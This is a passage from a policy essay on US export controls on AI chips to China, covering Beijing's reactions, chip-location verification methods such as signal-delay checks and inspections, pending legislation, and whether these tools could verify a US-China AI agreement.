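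Four days later, after Washington had announced the rule, her colleague Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He spoke hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for a return to consultation. Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI talks.

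Xi and Trump met two days after these statements and discussed AI. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and Bessent described an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. Qing had just named control of military AI as one of the subjects on which cooperation was stuck.

No public report shows Beijing suspending or refusing AI talks because of chip controls, although it has suspended talks over other disputes. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled military meetings and suspended climate talks. In July 2024, it halted nuclear arms control consultations over US weapons sales to Taiwan. Beijing seems either to be less angered by chip controls than by US support for Taiwan, or to value the AI talks more than the talks it suspended.

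This sequence gives the defenders some support, but it is limited. China was hosting the Shenzhen summit, and cancelling a meeting with the American president would have been very damaging for Xi. Talks also commit Beijing to very little. A government that no longer believes another country's promises might still discuss guardrails with it, but refuse to limit its own models in return for those promises. The events of November show that pressure doesn't prevent talks, but they don't show whether it prevents an agreement that would bind China, because Washington has not yet offered one.

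After the new rule, the foreign ministry's language hardened within four days, from general opposition to an accusation that Washington had gone against the leaders' understandings. Peter Wildeford's reply that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage is therefore not entirely right. The additional damage looks small, however, and nobody can yet say how long it will last.

### Whether easing restores trust

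Ales Ziegler argued on the EA Forum that withdrawing a hostile step wins back some of the trust it cost. Washington loosened several controls in 2025, so China's response should help to test this:

| American step | What China did afterwards | Explanation that doesn't involve trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025: allows the H20 again | Questions Nvidia about hidden functions and discourages purchases | Protecting Chinese chipmakers |
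| November 2025: suspends the rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms | Suspends its October mineral controls | Each was the price of the other |
| December 2025: allows the H200 | Keeps most of the chips out, but agrees to an AI dialogue and incident channel in 2026 | Protecting chipmakers, and alarm at new American models |

China's response to the H20 counts most against Ziegler's argument, because its regulators responded to an American concession by asking whether the chip was a trap. The evidence from the H200 is mixed. Cooperation on AI increased in the following year, as Ziegler would expect, but only in May 2026, around the time that Anthropic's Mythos model was worrying Chinese officials, and Beijing still avoided relying on the chips. The exchange of November 2025 shows that the two governments can keep a short-term bargain with little trust when each can quickly retaliate.

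None of this is a fair test of Ziegler's idea. Washington charged for the chips, and its Commerce Secretary said he wanted Chinese developers addicted to them, so the sales showed little goodwill. Washington also made new threats while it was easing controls. About two months after allowing the H20, it extended its blacklist to the affiliates of listed firms. In April 2026, when the H200 was newly on offer, a US House committee advanced a series of bills to tighten export controls, according to Chatham House. Beijing therefore had little time to see whether an American concession would last.

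A better test would begin with Washington easing export controls, promising not to change that relief for a fixed period, and keeping the promise. If Beijing trusted the promise, it would take steps that would hurt China if Washington broke it, such as letting Chinese companies build large data centres around American chips. Its refusal to do so in 2026 suggests that p remained low for chip promises, though its wish to protect Huawei would also explain the refusal.

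Easing the controls can be a bad way to get an agreement even if it restores trust. In the basic example, China won't sign once the controls are gone, however much it trusts Washington. If Beijing fears the race, easing could work, but only if it raised p from 0.35 to at least 0.8, which is a lot to expect from a gesture. Relief written into the agreement avoids this problem because China gets it only by signing.

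Washington could also keep its existing restrictions without adding new ones. This would ease the pressure somewhat, because Chinese companies would find ways around unchanged rules. If these workarounds added two points to China's no-deal outcome in a year, the lowest p at which China would sign would rise from 0.40 to 0.48. A freeze would therefore help only if it raised Beijing's estimate of p by more than 0.08 in that year.

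## How export enforcement checks where chips are and who uses them

Some defenders of the chip controls argue that enforcing them will also produce the tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Chinese companies evade the controls mainly by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, so American officials need to know where a chip goes after its sale, who controls it and what it is used for. In late 2026, officials still relied mostly on paperwork and occasional inspections. Nvidia had just announced that some customers would have to run tracking software, and most of the other tools were prototypes or proposals.

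*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that could work within about a year. (Grunewald also defended the controls on the EA Forum.) The paper separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who holds or rents it and what it is used for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do the checking itself, leave it to exporters, or rely on independent auditors that it accredits, although no accreditation scheme exists yet. The bureau is short of money and has outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough, so they favour methods in which companies do much of the work.

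| Method | Who checks | Data needed | Rating | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export paperwork | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Licences, invoices, shipping records | Low | BIS has the authority, but how often it checks is unclear |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | Serial numbers, inventories | High | In use |
| Fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Live video | Medium | In use for nuclear material, proposed for chips |
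| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor | Live video, inventories | Medium | Proposed |
| Random return of chips | BIS or auditor | Register of serial numbers and owners | High | Proposed |
| Signal delay | Chipmaker's servers | Reply times, a secret key in each chip | High | Prototype, with a first commercial tool |
| Stricter customer checks | Exporter or auditor | Ownership records, blacklists | Medium | Basic checks in use |
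| Audit of customer checks | Auditor | Exporters' files | Medium | Proposed |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor | Company records | Low | Proposed, though similar checks exist |
| Audit of rented compute | Cloud provider, then BIS or auditor | Usage logs, bills | Medium | Proposed |

The ratings in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and are not based on testing. "High" means that even a well-funded buyer with links to a state would find the method hard to evade. That rating looks generous for on-site inspections, because smugglers have allegedly fooled one already.

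### Paperwork and inspections

The cheapest check is to trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records, most of which software could read. But Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Once a reseller has the chips, the original seller is liable for a diversion only if it knew the reseller was planning one. Foreign resellers are also bound by American export law, but checking their records would usually require a foreign government's help. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore limit this check to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, though these sellers can still forge documents.

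Inspectors can check the serial numbers on chips in a data centre against those the company has reported. This takes a lot of staff time, and the bureau often has no suitable list to compare against, because its records cover what a customer has received over the years, not what the customer has now. Only data centres in one special licensing programme must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

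In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three men with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and other AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). All three had ties to the server maker Super Micro. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the men had already shipped the real servers to China, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.

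An inspector can detect replica chips by having the equipment switched on and testing whether a chip can prove its identity with the secret key stored inside it. A replica has no key and would fail. Testing every chip would take too long, but a random sample is enough to catch large-scale diversion. If a customer has sold a tenth of its chips to smugglers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30). If it has sold only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to sample about 300 chips to raise it above 95%.

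Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than visiting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings. Fixed cameras could film the racks, or staff could carry a camera wherever an auditor told them to go. The main danger is a fake feed generated by AI in real time. Auditors could make faking harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code, and by using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage.

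Under another proposal, the bureau would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office for inspection. This would disrupt data centres very little because operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

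A smuggler who still controlled the chip could bring it back before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier such as FedEx, which would make it harder to post the chip from the wrong country but would not stop someone from carrying it across the border first. The method would work much better against smugglers who have sold the chips and can't get them back.

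### A register of chips

Random returns need a register listing each chip's serial number and owner, and the bureau doesn't have one. With a register, inspectors would also know before arriving which chips should be in a building.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven of them include a register of chip locations. New chips would be fairly easy to register. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, so officials could list nearly every chip before it left the supply chain.

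Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it sometimes isn't. A register that began with new chips would leave out most of the chips already smuggled, and it would go out of date whenever a foreign company resold chips without reporting the sale.

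### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check by signal delay relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip, so that a server can recognise that chip's replies.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip combines the number with its key to produce a digital signature, and sends the signature back.
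4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new.
5. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The signal then has at most 5 milliseconds to travel in each direction. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 km from the server. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. If the chip takes 2 of the 10 milliseconds to compute its signature, only 4 remain for each direction and the limit in fibre is about 800 km.

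The speed of light in a vacuum is the safer figure to use, because someone trying to cheat could send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air almost as fast. This gives a looser limit on the chip's distance, but it is often enough to rule out China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within roughly 1 millisecond.

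Several servers can narrow down the location, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually identify the country and perhaps the city, but not the building.

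An owner can delay a chip's reply by sending it on a detour, which makes the chip look farther away. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where a chip is, because a chip in Malaysia on a bad connection can reply as slowly as one in Shenzhen. It is safer to make owners show that their chips are close to an approved server than to search for chips that seem to be in China.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that owners could use private fibre and other fast connections to shorten the delay. This works against a server that estimates distance from normal internet speeds, but not against one that uses only the speed of light. Stealing a chip's key would be more effective, because another machine close to the server could then answer for the chip. Taking control of a landmark server would also be more effective, because a smuggler could then falsify the measurements.

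The method also can't locate a chip that doesn't reply, and better engineering can't change that. The delay in a reply puts an upper limit on how far away the chip was when it answered. Without a reply, there is no delay to measure, and the chip could be broken, disconnected, in a warehouse or in China. If the server checks once a week, the chip may have been travelling for nearly a week before anyone notices. Chips are also out of contact during shipping, when smugglers often divert them.

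A server's failure to respond can still be useful if it leads to an inspection. In the Super Micro case, the real servers would either have responded from China or not responded, and the replicas could not have responded for them. This is a good reason to combine remote location checks with inspections, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

The chip software would cost an estimated $1 million or less to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the higher server estimate is less than 3% of the budget requested for the bureau. Following up on every chip that doesn't respond would probably cost far more.

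### Nvidia's tracking software

Researchers have built a basic version of the delay method for the H100, and Nvidia has been developing its own for the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software.

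The software uses signal delay and telemetry (data that the servers report about themselves) and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

The requirement, as announced, covers only one kind of customer. It excludes large cloud companies and businesses that buy servers for their own use, and chips already in China are unlikely to send reports. Nvidia also has a commercial reason not to look too hard for smuggling, since every smuggled chip was originally a sale. It did strengthen its own oversight. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a new head of compliance would answer to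 both chief executive Jensen Huang and the board. The announcement came three days before Huang faced questions in the Senate about smuggling.

### Who buys or rents the chips

Location checks don't help when a Chinese company rents chips that never leave Malaysia. For that, officials need to know who the customer is.

Exporters already do know-your-customer checks, usually by collecting a buyer's address, registration and accounts. For high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose that they also trace the real owners through the whole corporate structure and compare every name with the American blacklists. Commercial software can do much of this, but it depends on company records that may be incomplete or out of date. A careful smuggler can also set up a new company with no visible link to China. Because the check happens before the sale, it can't detect a buyer that is sold or takes on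 a Chinese tenant a year later.

Auditors could then confirm that exporters had done the checks. Companies have an incentive not to report their most doubtful customers, but the bureau could find some of these omissions by comparing the reports with shipping records.

Washington has introduced many customer checks through individual licences. The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied such checks across much of the world, and after withdrawing it the Trump administration imposed many of the same conditions country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers so that blacklisted parties can't get remote access, which means the check relies on a company that may itself be willing to break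 the rule.

The November 2026 rule on remote access makes exporters and data centres outside China do more of the work of finding out who the tenants are and who owns those tenants. The rule applies even if the American chip is a small part of a foreign-made server, according to Morrison Foerster. Sellers that use the exemption for American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries must report those shipments.

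The rule's threshold of about 760 H200s leaves a gap. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator needing a licence. It couldn't easily use the chips for one large training run, because the rule counts linked data centres together, but it could run trained models on them or do many smaller experiments.

### What customers do with the compute

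The simplest check on use compares a customer's stated plans with its normal business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would deserve a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the check to large customers and leave it to local auditors, who can get company records that an exporter in California can't. The check is easy to defeat by creating or buying a company with a plausible reason to use a lot of compute.

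An audit of rented compute is harder to cheat because it relies on logs and bills. The cloud provider would calculate each customer's total operations as it would for a training run, from the number of chips, their speed, how heavily they were used and for how long.

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy for 30 days. That comes to about 5.2 × 10^24 operations. Auditors who looked only at customers above 2 × 10^24 would check this one. But if the customer divided the work equally among four providers, each would report about 1.3 × 10^24, and the auditors would miss it. To catch this, providers would have to share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

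Such an audit is more intrusive than a customer check, and no American rule requires one yet. It also measures how much a customer computes but doesn't show what the computation is for. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of compute.

### Features that limit what a chip can do

Manufacturers could also build limits into the chip. Nvidia did a simple version of this when it slowed the connections between its A800 chips to satisfy the 2022 rules. A more flexible limit would be a licence stored in the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The chip would run only while the licence was valid, and the licence could expire after a certain time or amount of work. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, since the owner could load each new licence by hand.

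These features appear much less often than registers in the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Three included firmware licences, four included kill switches that would disable a chip, four included on-chip mechanisms that would help inspectors see what the chip was computing, and five included limits on connection speed.

Apart from fixed speed limits, chip features that restrict use are still proposals. They would counter smuggling better than location checks, because a stolen chip would stop working when its permit ran out. But a firmware flaw could let owners remove the limit from every chip of the same model. Older chips lack the security these features need, though inspectors might be able to monitor them from outside by measuring their power use and network traffic.

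Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that Washington can switch off. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in the H20, before any American law required them.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported or resold abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could base these checks on signal delay, inspections or statements from companies. The act wouldn't require chips to report or limit what their owners compute.

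The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies including Nvidia and AMD, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. However, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence two and a half weeks later, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

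The industry also fears losing exports. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, replied in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would increase sales by speeding up licences and opening new markets. They acknowledged that they would benefit from the act. Their argument is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where Washington restricts sales mainly because it fears diversion, but weaker for buyers who worry about American control of their data centres.

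Other critics think the act is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is a forum post by a writer with no legal background. Rehman argues that the bill's "periodic" inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but the bill sets only a maximum, and nothing in the quoted passages stops the department from acting sooner or inspecting without notice. A larger gap may be that the requirement applies to chips being exported or transferred, which seems to leave out those already installed abroad.

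### Remote access and the December defence bill

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). For nearly 20 years, the US government had held that providing cloud computing was not an export (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

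This would go further than the November rule, which restricts the movement of chips to data centres abroad. When a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, no chips leave the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the bill is meant to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export control, and that cloud providers would have to check their customers more closely. The main burden on the companies would be paperwork. Wise expects them to need more documentation for individual transactions as well as stricter customer checks. Supporters can reply that renting has become the easiest way round the chip controls, so checking only physical exports would miss much of the problem.

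In July, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, quoting Politico).

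*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last that negotiators needed. None of the bills had become law by 5 December. Congress still had to publish the final text of the defence bill and vote on it, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. A similar export bill was dropped from the 2025 package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

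Besides the Chip Security Act, the package includes the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines and require American permission to service restricted machines in China. The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also contains language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act.

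Congress would thus add better enforcement tools while removing some of the president's power to relax controls. If the ban began in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028, and Washington could not offer Blackwell chips in an AI deal before then without new legislation. It could still offer H200s, and Beijing might trust those licences slightly more if Congress had not objected within its 30 days.

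## Whether enforcement tools could verify an agreement that China signs

Washington can decide what to ask a chip buyer and refuse the licence if it dislikes the answer, without revealing anything about American data centres in return. These controls still slow China down even if some chips get through. But an AI agreement needs checks that both governments accept on their own territory. Undetected violations also do more harm under an agreement, because a country that keeps to the limit falls behind one that secretly breaks it.

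Mutual checks have four requirements that an export check can do without:

- a declared baseline, in which each government states how many AI chips it has and where they are, and the other can test the statement
- access to American sites as well as Chinese ones
- tools that neither government can secretly alter, either to hide a violation or to spy
- protection of secrets, so that inspectors can learn whether a data centre is complying without learning how its models work

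Most of the verification would have to happen at American sites, because American companies probably control most of the world's AI chips. Export enforcement applies only to chips that leave the country, so even if the Chip Security Act passes, it won't help Beijing find out whether American laboratories are secretly racing.

### Counting chips and accounting for their work

Two long studies describe what mutual checks would involve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to locate chips, to show that known chips are not doing a large training run, and to prove that test results come from the right model. They assumed that governments strongly wanted an agreement, but that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to get round it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on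 AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts. They broke the problem into four claims that a government would have to prove:

1. Its developers did the work they declared.
2. That work was within the rules.
3. Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no large undeclared data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will do so on the claim that is easiest to fake. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching secret work in a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The government will build a hidden one, so the inspectors' chance of catching the violation is 30%.

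Export enforcement mainly helps find undeclared data centres, and mostly those that use chips American companies sold. It does little to show what a data centre computes.

Inspectors could check a declared data centre for secret work by using power meters and other sensors to estimate how long its chips ran, then subtracting the time the declared work needed. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and the declared work accounts for 6.8 million. The remaining 400,000 chip-hours are far too few to train a leading model.

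Errors add up across a country, however. Suppose Chinese firms ran the 2.8 million H100-equivalents they can use for a year, with each chip busy 40% of the time and doing 10^15 operations a second when busy. If inspectors could explain 95% of that work, the other 5% would come to about 1.8 × 10^27 operations, or about 50 times what 10,000 of these chips would do in 100 days. Baker and colleagues therefore think that sensors outside the chips suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared work is not a major concern.

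Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the data and code.
2. The inspectors choose some of the saved points at random.
3. They repeat the training from each chosen point to the next, on computers that both governments trust.
4. If the results roughly match what the developer saved, the declaration passes.
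5. Only the verdict leaves the building, so the inspectors can't take the model with them.

The hard part of verification is finding computers that both governments trust. Each has to be confident that none of the many companies in the supply chain has built in a hidden weakness. Scher and Thiergart think reaching that confidence could take years of collaboration.

Their estimates of how long each component would take run from November 2024:

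| Component | Lead time | What export enforcement supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Sales records and some inventories abroad |
| Inspectors who count chips | Under 1 year | Staff with experience in other countries |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves a site | Under 2 years | Nothing |
| Matching power and network readings to approved work | Under 2 years | Nothing |
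| Location checks by signal delay | 2 to 4 years | Nvidia's software for some foreign customers |
| Secure processor sealed in a case with an existing AI chip | 1 to 3 years | Nothing |
| New AI chips with much stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 years | A possible push from the Chip Security Act |
| Data centre that both governments trust | Possibly years | Nothing |

Nvidia announced its location software about two years after these estimates, at the early end of the range. But Scher and Thiergart meant a system that could withstand a hostile state, and they doubted that existing chips protect their secret keys well enough.

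Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get round checks built into chips or attached to them until researchers make substantial progress, but they don't say when that might happen. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and espionage could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work. Research money has been scarce. Baker and colleagues mention grants for secure hardware of this kind of $4.1 million in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025. The total for both years is at most about 3% of the budget requested for the American export control bureau in fiscal year 2027.

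### Chips that American tools don't reach

Huawei's chips carry no American tracking software and don't appear in American companies' sales records. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips supply about a third of the compute that Chinese firms can use, and half of the compute located in China. If Chinese factories added a million H100-equivalents and imports stopped, Chinese-made chips would supply two-thirds of the compute located in China.

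Most of the remaining compute in China is no easier to monitor. A company that bought smuggled chips won't volunteer to run tracking software on them. American officials can most easily check the 37% of compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, because foreign operators keep logs and need American licences for new chips. If the November rule works, it will reduce this rented compute. China will then have less compute overall, but American officials will be able to inspect a smaller share of it.

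The usual reply is that so few factories make AI chips that governments could count the chips where they are made. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production at any factory they couldn't track. China's production is also concentrated, so a Chinese government that signed an agreement could open a small number of sites to inspectors. Inspections would require its consent, which American export law can't compel.

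The controls on memory and chipmaking machines help with this count for now. As long as Huawei depends on foreign memory, its supply limits how many of its best chips it can make, and inspectors could compare that limit with the number China declares. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tighter export controls might also lead China to build up its own chip supply faster. Once Chinese factories make enough memory, inspectors will lose this outside check.

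Smuggled chips are a different problem because they already exist and someone has to find them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Divided into groups of 5,000, the smuggled chips would fill 90 sites, each half the size of that threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to link such sites for a single training run, and a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford this even if it raised costs by 30%.

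China would have to declare these chips for the baseline to be complete. A Chinese company has little reason to report them if Washington would use the declaration to blacklist it and prosecute its suppliers. An agreement would therefore probably need an amnesty, and officials who have spent years pursuing smugglers might resist one.

Export-control investigations would still be useful. Shipping records and indictments show which companies received chips and roughly how many, so inspectors could compare them with China's declaration. Without this evidence, inspectors would hardly know how much smuggled compute to look for, since ChinaTalk's high estimate is about seven times its low estimate.

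Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models need less compute, searches for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of enforcement do. But if inspectors track all new chips, they have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement begins. The more chip smuggling Washington stops now, the fewer hidden chips inspectors will have to find in that search. This is probably the strongest argument that export enforcement helps prepare for an agreement.

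### The summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, meaning hidden features through which an outsider could monitor or control it. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' call for chip tracking and unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence about the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

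Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes the link to American enforcement plans as the most interesting part of the case. A week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location features to ensure that advanced chips "are not in countries of concern". China's Ministry of State Security had also just warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through backdoors. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and the likely fines of no more than 500,000 yuan were trivial for Nvidia. The greater threat was a formal security review. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in 2023, some Chinese companies had to remove its products.

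Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Beijing also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, so the dispute doesn't prove that its officials feared a backdoor. But the Action Plan had described location tracking as a way to keep chips out of China. If Washington proposed the same tool for an agreement, Chinese opponents could quote the plan against it. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese-designed device in a Californian data centre.

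Nvidia also opposes built-in controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a remote off switch would help hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia does not object to optional software that the customer controls. But it now requires some foreign cloud companies to run its tracking software, which is harder to describe as optional and may make Chinese buyers more suspicious.

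### Tools and inspections that both might accept

Baker and colleagues propose attaching separate monitoring devices to AI chips instead of relying on security features inside them. Built-in features would be hard to secure because AI chips are complicated and their designers put speed first, and each government would distrust the other's suppliers. Security hardware has a poor record even without a hostile government involved. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If inspectors found a similar flaw in 4 million AI chips costing $30,000 each, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

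A device that only measures power use or copies network traffic can be much simpler. Both countries could use the same published design, or develop one together. Each could take apart a random sample to check for anything added to the design, and physically limit how much data the devices send out. This would address much of China's complaint about the H20, because Chinese engineers would know what was in the device and American data centres would use the same one.

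Chips from both countries might eventually support some of the same checks. Confidential Computing is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's secrets. Nvidia already offers a version, and Huawei has announced plans for one. Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could defeat the existing versions.

Inspectors also cannot yet show reliably that a data centre is only running finished models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that inspectors could be confident of substantially slowing secret training only if they did at least one of three things: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that training progress is lost, or recompute enough of the output to leave almost no room for hidden messages. It reports no known prototype that meets any of these standards.

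A cruder method needs no new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry text to and from a finished model but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them by camera without seeing any code. The method would also block some permitted work, such as generating video, and new training methods might get round it.

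Nvidia designed chips around the 2022 US limit on connection speed. A limit on whole groups of chips would be stricter, but developers would have the same incentive to work around it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that an agreement needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read their code, messages and computing logs. To look for hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that companies declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

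Inspectors with that much access would learn a company's newest methods. AI Frontiers replies that governments can already steal them by hacking or by placing spies on the staff. Even if they can, theft takes time and may fail, while an inspector could read about a method as soon as an engineer wrote it down. An American lead in chips would reduce the damage, because China couldn't use a stolen method on the same scale. The controls might therefore make Washington more willing to admit inspectors, though Beijing would have no such protection.

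Large projects are also hard to keep secret from their own staff, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so this safeguard will weaken.

Engineers from both countries would also need a place to work on joint design. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That dialogue seems a better place for joint design than an agency whose job is to keep chips from China.

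### What the controls add to each kind of agreement

For an incident hotline, export enforcement is irrelevant, because neither government has to count chips or inspect data centres.

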